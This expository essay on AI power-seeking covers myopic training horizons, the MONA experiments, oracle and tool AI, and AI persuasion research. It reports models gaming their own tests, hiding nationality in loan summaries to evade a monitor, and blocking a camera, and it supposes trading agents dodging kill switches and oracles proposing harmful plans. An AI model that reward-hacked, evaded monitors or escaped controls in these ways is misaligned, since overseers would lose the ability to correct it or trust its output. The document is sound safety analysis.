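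Regulators now have to consider trading systems with broader models of the world. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the UK financial system, warned that an AI model might learn that market crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. A system that did this would be much closer to power-seeking than Knight's router, because it would be trying to change the conditions it operated in.

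In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, considered what would happen if many AI agents responded to the same event in the same way. According to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, she said they could increase volatility during a crisis, especially if they had drifted from their original objectives. She also said investors still used AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, so her warning was about future use. The Bank is studying the problem with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

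Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports that Breeden considered it unrealistic to keep a person involved in every decision. The Bank is therefore considering circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the whole market. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes her asking whether the financial system can "observe and contain" what AI agents do, which is close to Carlsmith's test.

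In November 2026, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents might collude or threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee's assessment that month examined agents interacting across different financial institutions (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

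A market-wide kill switch would not depend on an agent's cooperation, because an exchange can refuse to carry out the agent's trades. That makes it a stronger safeguard than an off switch on the agent's own computer. But an agent that understood the switch could sell before it took effect, or move its trading to a market the switch did not cover. The programs of 2010 and 2012 could not have planned either move.

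## Highly capable systems with short horizons

The trading programs of 2010 and 2012 had very short horizons, but they did no real planning, so a longer horizon would not have made them seek power. A short horizon matters more in a system that understands people and computers, searches thoroughly and can act on the internet. Researchers call such a system myopic if its horizon of concern is short, even when it can complete long tasks.

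A short horizon of concern could well be enough on its own to keep an otherwise capable system safe, because gaining power usually means giving something up now for a benefit later.

### Myopia as a safeguard

Carlsmith's 2021 report discusses myopia as one way to stop a planner from seeking power. Gaining and using power takes time, so power is worth less to a system that cares about the next hour than to one that cares about the next century. But Carlsmith adds that an extremely capable system might be able to gain and use power in a short time.

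In a later report, *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), he treats the relevant span as the episode, the stretch of activity over which training rewards a system. If a takeover would need six months, a system that wants only the reward in a shorter episode has no incentive to support one. *Scheming AIs* also describes an exception, a system that wants the reward recorded for its episode never to change. Such a system has a reason to protect the record indefinitely, and so to gain and keep power, even if the episode lasted a minute. Developers could create this goal by accident if they edit rewards after an episode has ended.

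Myopia also has drawbacks, which give developers both safety and commercial reasons to lengthen a system's horizon of concern. Carlsmith points out that if a user asks for help building a bomb, the developer wants the model to refuse even if the bomb will not go off for a decade. A system that cared only about the current conversation would not care about the later explosion, so people would have to use training or supervision to make it refuse. He also expects customers to want systems that pursue longer-term goals, such as a company's profit over the next year.

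### Discounting and cutoffs

A simple example shows how short a horizon has to be. Suppose a system earns a reward of 1 per step if it carries on as usual. It can instead spend *k* steps gaining power, earning nothing, and then earn *M* per step forever.

One way to shorten a horizon is to discount the future. With a discount factor *g* between 0 and 1, a reward one step away counts for *g* times its value, and a reward two steps away for *g*² times its value. Carrying on as usual is worth 1 + *g* + *g*² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − *g*). Gaining power is worth *g*ᵏ*M*/(1 − *g*), so it is the better option if *g*ᵏ*M* is greater than 1, or equivalently if *g* is greater than *M*^(−1/*k*). The sum 1/(1 − *g*) also serves as an effective horizon, measured in steps.

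The other way is a hard cutoff, where the next *H* steps count in full and later ones don't count. Carrying on is worth *H*, and gaining power is worth (*H* − *k*)*M*. The second is larger only if *H* is greater than *kM*/(*M* − 1).

| Steps to gain power (*k*) | Reward afterwards (*M*) | Discount factor must exceed | Effective horizon at that factor | Cutoff must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.933 | 15 steps | 20 steps |
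| 10 | 10 | 0.794 | 4.9 steps | 11.1 steps |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.501 | 2 steps | 10.01 steps |
| 3 | 2 | 0.794 | 4.8 steps | 6 steps |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.1 steps | 3.003 steps |

When a system discounts future rewards, a large enough prize makes up for any degree of short-sightedness except a discount factor of exactly 0. With a prize of 1,000, for example, a system with an effective horizon of only two steps will spend ten steps gaining power. The geometric mean follows the same pattern, since a high enough score on one dimension makes up for a low score on another unless the low score is exactly 0.

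A hard cutoff is closer to the conjunctive view. The system will not start a plan that takes longer than its horizon, however large the reward, because it would never collect anything it cared about. But the cutoff has to be shorter than the quickest route to power, and greater skill can shorten that route. If a step is a day, a 30-day cutoff rules out a six-month plan but not a two-week plan that doubles the daily reward, since that plan is worthwhile under any cutoff over 28 days. Carlsmith's caveat about extremely capable systems concerns *k*, and it applies to both ways of shortening the horizon.

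Risk, by contrast, raises the discount factor needed to make an attempt worthwhile. If the attempt succeeds one time in a hundred and failure ends all reward, a prize of 1,000 has an expected value of only 10, so the discount factor has to exceed 0.794 instead of 0.501. A short horizon is therefore a more effective safeguard when people can detect and stop attempts, and a less effective one when the system rarely fails.

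### What the theorems on power-seeking cover

The best-known mathematical treatment of the subject is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). It studies agents in a simplified world with a finite number of states. The agent always knows the current state and always acts in the way that best satisfies its reward function. A state gives an agent more power if the agent can do better from there, on average, across many possible reward functions.

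Turner and colleagues prove that when one action leaves open every option that another does, plus others, the first action is optimal under most reward functions. They count reward functions by swapping rewards between states, so "most" does not depend on one particular choice of goals. Some of these results hold at every discount factor, provided the two sets of options match closely, including in their timing. Their result about steering towards the larger set of final outcomes, which covers many cases of avoiding shutdown, applies to agents that maximise long-run average reward (a discount factor approaching 1).

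A small example shows how the discount factor, *g*, affects whether an agent should avoid shutdown. The agent can accept shutdown, a state with a fixed reward per step, or pass through a waiting state and then settle permanently in the best of nine others. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The probability that avoiding shutdown is optimal is 0.5 + 0.4*g*, which is 90 per cent for an agent that gives the distant future full weight (*g* = 1), 70 per cent at *g* = 0.5, and 50 per cent for an agent that looks only at the next state (*g* = 0). In this example, the tendency to avoid shutdown weakens gradually as the agent becomes more short-sighted, and disappears at *g* = 0.

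The theorems do not identify a discount factor that would make a real system safe. They describe optimal behaviour, whereas training produces systems that are imperfect at earning reward and may have learned to pursue a different goal. Developers also do not draw reward functions at random. The theorems support the claim that power is useful for many goals, but they do not show how often trained systems will pursue it.

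### Short-term systems as a defence

A myopic system might be safe and still not make the world much safer, because someone else could build a far-sighted one. In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over by playing “3-dimensional chess”*, Barak and Edelman argue that people with short-term systems could compete successfully against a far-sighted one.

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if others can judge the result on its merits, as with a bridge design, a piece of software or a choice of stocks for the coming week. Long-term goals, such as running a country or taking over the world, require planning across large scales of time, complexity and numbers of people. Barak and Edelman accept that someone may build a powerful AI with long-term goals, but they doubt the stronger hypothesis that only such systems will be powerful in several key domains. They argue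 that loss of control requires the stronger hypothesis, because the long-term system would have to defeat people who use short-term systems to write their software, secure their computers and monitor other AIs.

Their main reason is that intelligence helps less as the horizon grows. Better models and more data have made weather forecasts much more accurate a few days ahead, but the advantage of complex models over simple averages shrinks at longer range. If the same is true of politics and business, an AI engineer will easily outperform a human engineer, but an AI chief executive may do little better than a human one with AI advisers.

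They support this with the scores of Swedish men in army entrance tests. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, although the company heads earned three times as much. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent. This evidence is thin. Heads of larger companies scored higher in the same data, so ability may matter to leadership. The data also cover only the human range, so they provide little evidence about what a much greater advantage would do.

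They also argue that systems are hard to train over long horizons. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever of a system's actions lead to reward. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of reaching a dead end, 60 per cent of attempts survive 10 steps but only 0.6 per cent survive 100, so a reward at the end of a long task gives little information. The growth in METR's task lengths suggests that this obstacle is less severe than it looked in 2022, although those figures measure the horizon of competence, not the horizon of concern.

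The hardest part of Barak and Edelman's case to accept is the claim that a takeover needs elaborate long-range strategy. A system that cannot predict the next decade can still gather money, computers and allies, and decide later how to use them. This takes more patience than foresight, because these resources are useful in almost any future. Barak and Edelman could answer that people with short-term systems can gather resources too, and that people already restrain ambitious rivals with laws, security and threats of retaliation. That defence works as long as the short-term systems stay on people's side.

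### How short-term training could produce long-term goals

Barak and Edelman think short-term training will usually produce short-term goals. They imagine a system that writes software and also the tests for its later work. It could write a faulty test, losing some reward now to earn more on later tasks, but they consider this worry unfounded if training rewards each task separately. They compare this system to GPT-3, an early language model that learned to predict the next word of human writing. GPT-3 could have made its own text very easy to predict by endlessly repeating "blah", but it did not learn to do this because its training never rewarded it for making later words predictable.

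Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that short-term training could go wrong in two ways. One begins with short-term tampering. A company that trains a system to write code can judge the code by reading it or by checking the results of running it. Checking the results usually gives better information, but it also rewards code that only appears to work, for example because it alters logs, fakes user reports or hides evidence of faults.

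The company may discover some of the tampering months later, through conversations with users or missing revenue, and train the system not to do it again. The system might learn to stop tampering, or it might learn to avoid only the tampering that someone would eventually discover, which requires it to care about events months ahead. In the second case, the company would have created a long-term goal while trying to correct a short-term one. This resembles the exception in *Scheming AIs*, since a later correction in effect extends the period that counts in training.

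Selection alone could produce the same result. Suppose 5 per cent of a company's candidate systems have long-term goals and behave well for now, while the other 95 per cent take short-term opportunities to tamper. If each round of late checks removes 90 per cent of the tamperers and none of the others, the share with long-term goals rises to 34 per cent after one round and 84 per cent after two. Christiano loosely guessed a 40 per cent chance that tampering would become a significant problem under roughly the training methods of the time.

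Christiano's other reply is that a system may acquire a long-term goal by chance and then behave well in training to protect it. Training changes systems that score badly, so a system that understood this would aim for a high score whatever its long-term goal. Many long-term goals would therefore lead to the same good behaviour, while the only short-term goal that would do so is the narrow one of scoring well. Christiano called this speculative but plausible, and gave it about a 25 per cent chance of becoming a serious problem that resists simple fixes.

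The stronger hypothesis requires every powerful system to have long-term goals, and neither reply shows that they all will. Companies also have reasons to avoid deceptive software, as they do with dishonest employees. The replies are stronger objections to the defence, because people cannot rely on the systems guarding against a far-sighted AI if some of them have hidden long-term goals and nobody can tell which.

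### Repeated planning

A system can also act as if it were far-sighted without acquiring a long-term goal. For example, a program could write the plan it predicts will bring a company the most profit over ten years, carry out the first step, then write a new plan and repeat the process. Each task is short, and training could reward each plan immediately by comparing it with plans from human experts. Yet over many rounds, the program acts as if it were pursuing profit over ten years. If the plan it predicts will be most profitable involves gaining control over regulators, the program will begin to do so.

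This program can technically be called myopic, since its only goal is to write a good plan now. But a good plan here is one that works over ten years, and a cutoff on the program's own rewards does not shorten that horizon.

The quality of a short-horizon AI's long-range plans depends heavily on who judges them. Carlsmith describes a person who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but does not know how. An AI proposes the next steps and cares only about the reward the person gives for each proposal. Checking a proposal is often easier than inventing one, and if the person can recognise good steps, the AI earns the most reward by proposing them. The person then gets a superhuman long-range plan without building a system that has long-term goals. If the person judges poorly, Carlsmith expects plans that look good but fail, rather than plans aimed at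 an AI takeover.

He accepts several reasons for pessimism, including that people may be unable to check the most important plans, and that someone could fairly easily turn a powerful but short-sighted system into a long-term optimiser. With the repeated-planning program, an operator might only need to replace the person who approves each step with a few lines of code that approve every step.

### The MONA experiments

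Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested a training method based on the same division of labour, in which the system is short-sighted and its overseer looks ahead. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls it myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a system takes more than one step to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

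Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the action with the highest immediate reward plus expected later rewards. MONA drops the later rewards and adds an approval score:

- Ordinary training: reward now + expected future rewards
- MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval of the action

The approval score is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. In the discounting example, MONA sets *g* to 0, so the system gains nothing from a later prize unless the overseer approves of the steps that lead to it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in a simple causal model, the system has no incentive to influence later states or rewards when it chooses an action. It does have an incentive to influence the approval of that action, for instance by misleading the overseer.

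#### Writing tests and code

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. This is close to the case Barak and Edelman had imagined. Both training methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training let the reward for the code influence how the model learned to write the tests.

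After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was exploiting this. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model used Python's sorting function and received less measured reward, but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The result supports Barak and Edelman's claim that rewarding each task separately prevents this kind of manipulation. It also shows how quickly the manipulation appears when training connects just two tasks.

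#### Hiding nationality in loan applications

In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded answer, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

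The ordinarily trained model exceeded that limit while almost never triggering a monitor for mentions of nationality. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant, whom the data favoured, more positively than an English applicant with identical finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's score fell sharply. The MONA model stayed near the 0.4 limit, and changing the nationality made little difference to its score.

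The monitor did not cause the model to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, yet the ordinarily trained model still encoded it indirectly. They suspect that earlier training had made the model less likely to mention nationality.

#### Blocking a camera

The remaining experiment used a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected one going in. But the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole for twice the reward. Here the researchers could vary the number of steps that counted in training (the optimisation horizon), and lengthening it made camera-blocking more common.

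Farquhar and colleagues also changed the number of boxes needed to block the camera. When the hack took more steps, they could allow a longer horizon before the agent learned it, as the cutoff example predicts. They knew how long the hack was, but developers of a real system would have to guess the length of the shortest dangerous plan. Farquhar and colleagues advise a conservative estimate.

In a further test, MONA trained this behavior out of an agent that already blocked the camera every time. This suggests that the method works by changing what training rewards, and that it can work even after the agent has discovered the hack.

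#### Costs and limits

Training a system with MONA means giving up strategies that people cannot understand, including good ones. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a system trained with MONA would struggle to produce such a move, because an overseer would not have approved it in advance. A company that adopted MONA while its competitors did not might therefore have a weaker product. Farquhar and colleagues consider the method probably unnecessary for the systems that existed when they wrote, and they recommend monitoring first.

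The method also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming experiment, a model could write code that checks for the expected tests and returns the stored answers. Designers must keep each step too small for the system to do unacceptable harm within it, which is a practical form of Carlsmith's caveat. Farquhar and colleagues write that this limit may be a severe constraint for strongly superhuman systems, and nobody knows how small the steps would need to be.

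Approval must not depend on what happens after the action. When the researchers based it on how a frozen copy of the model finished the loan task, the hidden nationality came back, because the system learned to write summaries that influenced the copy. At the extreme, if the overseer watches the whole outcome before approving, the method becomes ordinary training. The requirement therefore rules out feedback from real outcomes, which is the most accurate kind and the kind Christiano expected companies to want.

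Even with good approval, MONA removes the incentive to plan long hacks but doesn't guarantee that a system will avoid them. A system might take the early steps of a long hack because they look good for other reasons, and then find the rest within its horizon. In the example with a prize of 2, a system with an eight-step cutoff would never begin a ten-step plan, but it would finish one if luck or ordinary work had already taken it through the first seven steps. A system might also have acquired long-term goals from other parts of its training.

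*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, examines the camera experiment further. In the data DeepMind released, the ordinarily trained agent blocked the camera in 91.5 per cent of cases and did the intended task in 7.7 per cent. The MONA agent never blocked the camera and did the intended task in 99.9 per cent of cases. These figures confirm the published contrast, but they come from the original runs, so they are not an independent replication.

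The MONA agent in those runs had a perfect overseer, whose approval was based on an ideal solution to the task. Heath replaced this overseer with a program that learned from examples to tell intended behaviour from hacking. His best agent also never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. He trained it for 1,536 steps, against roughly a million in the original, and attributes the failures to too little training. An agent that rarely pushes a box into a hole has not shown that it would resist a better strategy, so the fact that it never blocked the camera is weak evidence of safety.

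In all these experiments, the hacks were short and the systems were far from able to take power. The results are good evidence that the training horizon affects which multi-step hacks a system learns, but the experiments did not test whether a short horizon would hold back a system that could do great harm in one step.

### Restricting long-term planners

Some researchers want governments to limit the planning horizon of the most capable systems. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) focuses on long-term planning agents, which choose between plans by how well they expect each to serve a goal over a long period. If such an agent's goal is to maximise its reward and people can withhold it, the agent has an incentive to take control away from them.

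Cohen and colleagues argue that nobody can test a sufficiently capable agent with a long planning horizon both safely and reliably. A test is dangerous if it gives the agent a real chance to take control. Otherwise it may be uninformative, because the agent could recognise the test and behave well until a better chance came. They conclude that governments should not permit developers to build such agents, and should closely control the resources needed to build them. Their proposal assumes only that a long horizon makes a very capable system too dangerous to build, not that a short horizon makes every system safe.

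Turner had already disputed a premise of this reasoning in his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. He argues that reward shapes a system during training but does not necessarily become the system's goal. If he is right, training over a long horizon does not by itself produce an agent that schemes to control its reward, so a restriction based on the training method could prohibit some harmless systems. It could also miss dangerous ones, since Christiano's replies describe systems that acquire long-term goals from short-term training.

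How much developers would lose by complying with the restriction depends on whether Barak and Edelman's stronger hypothesis is right. They would lose little if short-term systems can do most valuable work, but if long-term planners are much more useful, every company and country has a reason to evade the rule. Carlsmith expects that people may well train long-term planners even where short-term systems would do.

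Regulators would also have to decide which systems plan for the long term. The repeated-planning program is rewarded for one short task at a time, so its developer could call it short-sighted even though its plans run for ten years. The definition used by Cohen and colleagues could cover it because the program ranks plans by their long-term results, but an inspector would need to know how it ranks them. Osogami's proposed limit on consecutive actions without human involvement would avoid this problem because an inspector can count actions without knowing what the system is planning for. But this cruder rule would restrict a long, harmless task as much as the early steps of a takeover.

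## Systems that can only answer questions

A system's planning horizon is hard to inspect, but anyone can check whether it has access to a bank account, a robot or the internet. Developers could therefore make a system's search and world model as strong as they like and only let it write text. Such a system would resemble a chess engine, which searches deeply but can take only a few kinds of action, except that its world model would include people, companies and computers.

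In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom define an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They think even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. The definition restricts only what the system does, so an oracle may or may not have objectives of its own. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom points out that an oracle with an objective could have a reason to escape its confinement, because more computing power and influence over which questions it gets would help it answer well.

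Suppose an oracle scores 0.9 for horizon, search effort and world model, but 0.1 for range of action. Its minimum is 0.10, its geometric mean 0.52 and its average 0.70. It rates as no more dangerous than the chess engine under the minimum, but as more dangerous than the assistant with tools under either of the other two rules.

### From advice to harm

The argument that a narrow range of action does not protect people has three premises:

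1. People carry out the oracle's advice.
2. Some of the advice is too complex for them to check.
3. A search for plans that work can return plans with harmful steps, even if nobody intended the harm.

If all three are true, people may themselves carry out a harmful plan that they believe is good. It is hard to deny that people will act on the advice, since an oracle that everyone ignored would be useless.

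Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, defends the other two in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He was answering Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had argued that an AI that only reports its findings would be far safer than one that acts on them.

Yudkowsky uses Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, to show how hard it can be to check an oracle's answers. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. Similarly, an oracle might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, when no human can work out whether the protein will fold as predicted.

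Users could demand plans that they can understand, but the program then needs a rule for judging whether they understand. Yudkowsky simplified a reader's example of how such a rule can go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and predicts that the patient will respond by committing suicide. This answer satisfies both the request and the rule, since the suicide gets rid of the disease at no cost and the patient understood the answer.

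The premise about search is the least obvious of the three. Yudkowsky begins with a map program, which takes shortcuts instead of comparing every possible route. These shortcuts may guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best one, so the route the program returns depends partly on them. For a much harder problem, the plan would depend on both the user's goal and the kinds of plan the program could easily generate.

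Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, applies the argument to the whole space of plans in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He imagines a plan drawn at random from those that would achieve some enormously ambitious technological goal. He expects that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, because plans that powerful tend to involve gathering resources and overcoming obstacles, whoever wrote them. If he is right, such a plan is dangerous even when the planner has no goals and no means of acting.

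An invented example shows how selection could produce this result. Suppose one in 100 candidate plans contains a harmful step, such as bribing an inspector. Scores for how well the plans work follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful plans score 1 point higher on average because the harmful step helps.

| Lowest acceptable score, compared with the average harmless plan | Share of acceptable plans that contain a harmful step |
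|---|---|
| No minimum | 1% |
| 2 points higher | 7% |
| 3 points higher | 15% |
| 4 points higher | 30% |
| 5 points higher | 53% |

The more ambitious the request, the more likely the program is to return a harmful plan, although nothing in its design favours harm. This result assumes that harmful steps help plans succeed. If they made no difference to the score, the share of harmful plans would stay at 1 per cent at every level of ambition, and if they made plans less likely to work, the share would fall as ambition rose. Harmful steps are probably more useful for goals that other people oppose, such as dominating a market, than for finding a protein that binds to a virus.

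Bensinger's random draw is also unlike any real search. A language model learns from human writing, so the plans it considers first will resemble the plans people write, most of which do not kill anyone. This is less reassuring for goals beyond human ability, because the model has no successful human plans to imitate.

In the earlier essay *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky asks whether an oracle thinks about the consequences of its answers, and whether it cares about them in the same way as its user. An oracle that ignores the consequences will not warn the user about a harmful step. One that considers them but values them differently from the user has a reason to choose answers that lead to the outcomes it prefers.

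### Reporting instead of acting

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reproduces Karnofsky's argument at length. The argument starts with Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Tricking the user would serve no purpose, because the program does not have the goal of getting them to take a particular route.

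According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent differ in one instruction. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool reports it along with its likely intermediate results and other options that scored well. A programmer can choose to have the program report the answer wherever the calculation is a separate step, and Karnofsky thought this was possible with most or all modern software.

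He distinguished tools from oracles. In the discussions he had read, an oracle was an agent either locked in a box or carefully designed to want to be helpful. A tool would not want anything, so it might misunderstand a question but would not deliberately mislead the person who asked it.

Karnofsky mainly rejects the premise that people cannot check the advice. He expected a tool to show its users its reasoning and predictions clearly, so they could find a harmful step before taking it. His point about motives does not rebut the premise about search, because a program with no motives can still return a harmful plan if harmful plans score well. In one commenter's example, a tool reports a plan for peace on earth and waits for its user to press Enter, and two years later only crickets are left alive.

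Yudkowsky replied that reporting is difficult too. Nobody can read a tree of billions of positions, so the program has to choose a summary. If it chooses the one that will give the user the most accurate beliefs, it has to model the user and predict the effect of each possible summary. It is then choosing text for its effect on a person, which Karnofsky hoped a tool would avoid.

Karnofsky also answered several objections to the idea that a tool could stay a tool:

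- Some people argued that a tool would need to gather data, which is itself a kind of action. He replied that it could work from fixed data and explain what else it would like to know.
- To the objection that an AI that improves itself must become an agent, he replied that the process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool.
- Others expected people to build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He thought this called for security measures to stop them, not for a theory of how to make agents friendly.

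Anyone who gives the last reply concedes that a tool's safety depends on its owners. Changing only the final line of Karnofsky's own sketch of the program would turn the tool into an agent.

Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning excludes a system that writes plans without any objective of its own, which leads to a different objection. Someone who uses this definition can accept all three premises and still deny that they describe power-seeking. If such a system produces a harmful plan, the result is an accident, though it might be far worse than Knight Capital's. The objection does not apply to an oracle that chooses its answers to promote an objective.

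### Removing the goals as well

Bengio and colleagues want to remove a system's goals as well as its means of acting. Their proposed "Scientist AI" combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Both track their own uncertainty. The system would learn to explain what people write and do, rather than to imitate and please them as current language models do.

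This proposal avoids the premise about search, because a system that estimates probabilities does not search for plans that work. Bengio and colleagues also expect more computing power to make the system safer by bringing it closer to the single best solution of their training objective, which is to give the correct probabilities. This claim concerns the ideal result of training, and their 2025 paper is a research plan that does not test how close a real system would come.

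A user could easily add the search back. For example, a short program could ask the Scientist AI how likely a company's profits are to double under each of a million strategies, then keep the strategy with the highest probability. The combination would be a planning oracle, and the strategy it chose could include harmful steps for the same reason as before. Bengio and colleagues propose using the system as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high. People would still have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept.

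Forecasts can also cause the events they predict. Suppose a bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast, or if the forecast is reassuring. If the forecast is alarming, customers withdraw their money and the chance rises to 95 per cent. Forecasts of 10 and 95 per cent would both be accurate. A common scoring rule penalises a forecast by the square of the difference between it and the result, counting a failure as 1 and survival as 0. The average penalty is 0.09 for the reassuring forecast and 0.0475 for the alarming one, so training on real outcomes would reward the system for making the bank fail.

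To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if it did not exist or had no influence. In that world, the bank fails 10 per cent of the time, so an alarming forecast would score badly. But the answers may be wrong when people act on them. For example, a traffic forecast made this way could predict that a road will be empty, and the road would then fill with drivers who had read the forecast.

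### How persuasive text can be

People do not follow all advice, so an oracle's range of action depends partly on how well it persuades them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, after which participants rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, and the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people. The debaters chose the topics,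 did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
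| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place. The figure for the AI's lead over them comes from a comparison within one experiment. On the same basis, its lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to someone from one of the human groups.

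The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also reduced its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants seemed largely unable to tell the two apart, since the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had made things up. This supports the premise that people cannot check an oracle's advice, although participants had only a few minutes and little reason to check the claims.

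The remaining experiment measured an action. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Giving away part of a small bonus is very different from carrying out a harmful plan. No participant was asked to break the law, take a serious risk, deceive a colleague or keep working at something for months. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and nobody else was there to object. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the humans they tested, and that human persuaders may be harder to outperform when the listener already trusts them.

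The effects also faded. In a follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. An oracle that depended on persuasion for a plan lasting years would probably have to keep persuading people, and the experiments did not test whether repeated conversations have a cumulative effect.

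An oracle might not need to persuade most people, however. If only one person in 1,000 would agree to a harmful request, a system that made the request to 1,000 people would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one who would agree, assuming their decisions were independent. People who have asked for a plan and want it to work may also need very little persuasion to follow it.

### A board that follows its oracle

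Imagine a company that makes control equipment for water utilities. Its board asks an oracle how the company could become the largest supplier in the country within five years. The oracle has no accounts, no internet connection and no memory of earlier questions. It returns a 60-step plan. The directors have always received good advice from the oracle, and they decide to follow the plan.

The early steps are ordinary. The company buys a smaller rival and offers its customers free monitoring software. At step 31, it moves their pumps to a single remote-control system, which is cheaper to run. At step 40, it installs a program the oracle wrote to run the pumps, because human operators respond too slowly. At step 45, it closes the old control rooms to save money. The company gains customers throughout, but a program that no employee fully understands now controls the water supply of many cities.

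| What the plan needed | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| The objective and the five-year horizon | The board, in its question |
| Search effort | The oracle |
| World model | The oracle, with details of the company from the board |
| Range of action | The board, with its money, contracts and staff |

The oracle only wrote text, and people supplied the entire range of action. If the board's ability to act scores 0.9, the oracle and the board together score 0.9 on every dimension, so the minimum rises from 0.1 to 0.9 even though the oracle hasn't changed. The conjunctive view can still be right about this case only if the profile covers both the oracle and the people who follow its advice.

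Unlike a browser or a robot arm, people can refuse to carry out a step. The directors could ask an engineer to review step 31, and a regulator could block it. At any point before step 40, the directors could stop following the plan, and the oracle could do nothing except write more text. After step 45, stopping the program could mean cutting off the water. The oracle's narrow range of action therefore stops protecting people when the company gives the oracle's program control of the pumps and removes the other way of running them.

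Whether this is an accident or a loss of control depends on why the oracle proposed these steps. If it has no objective of its own, it included them because they scored well on market share. A director who objected could ask for a plan without them and would get the next-best one. The program at the pumps might fail badly, but it would not resist engineers trying to replace it unless it is itself a planner with an objective.

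If the oracle has an objective, such as installing its software as widely as possible, it has a reason to propose the same step again under another name. It could also write a program that is hard to remove. The directors might at first see no difference between this oracle and one without an objective, because both could give them the same 60 steps. If the directors had wanted to hold the cities to ransom from the start, this would be a case of misuse.

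### Restricting the answers

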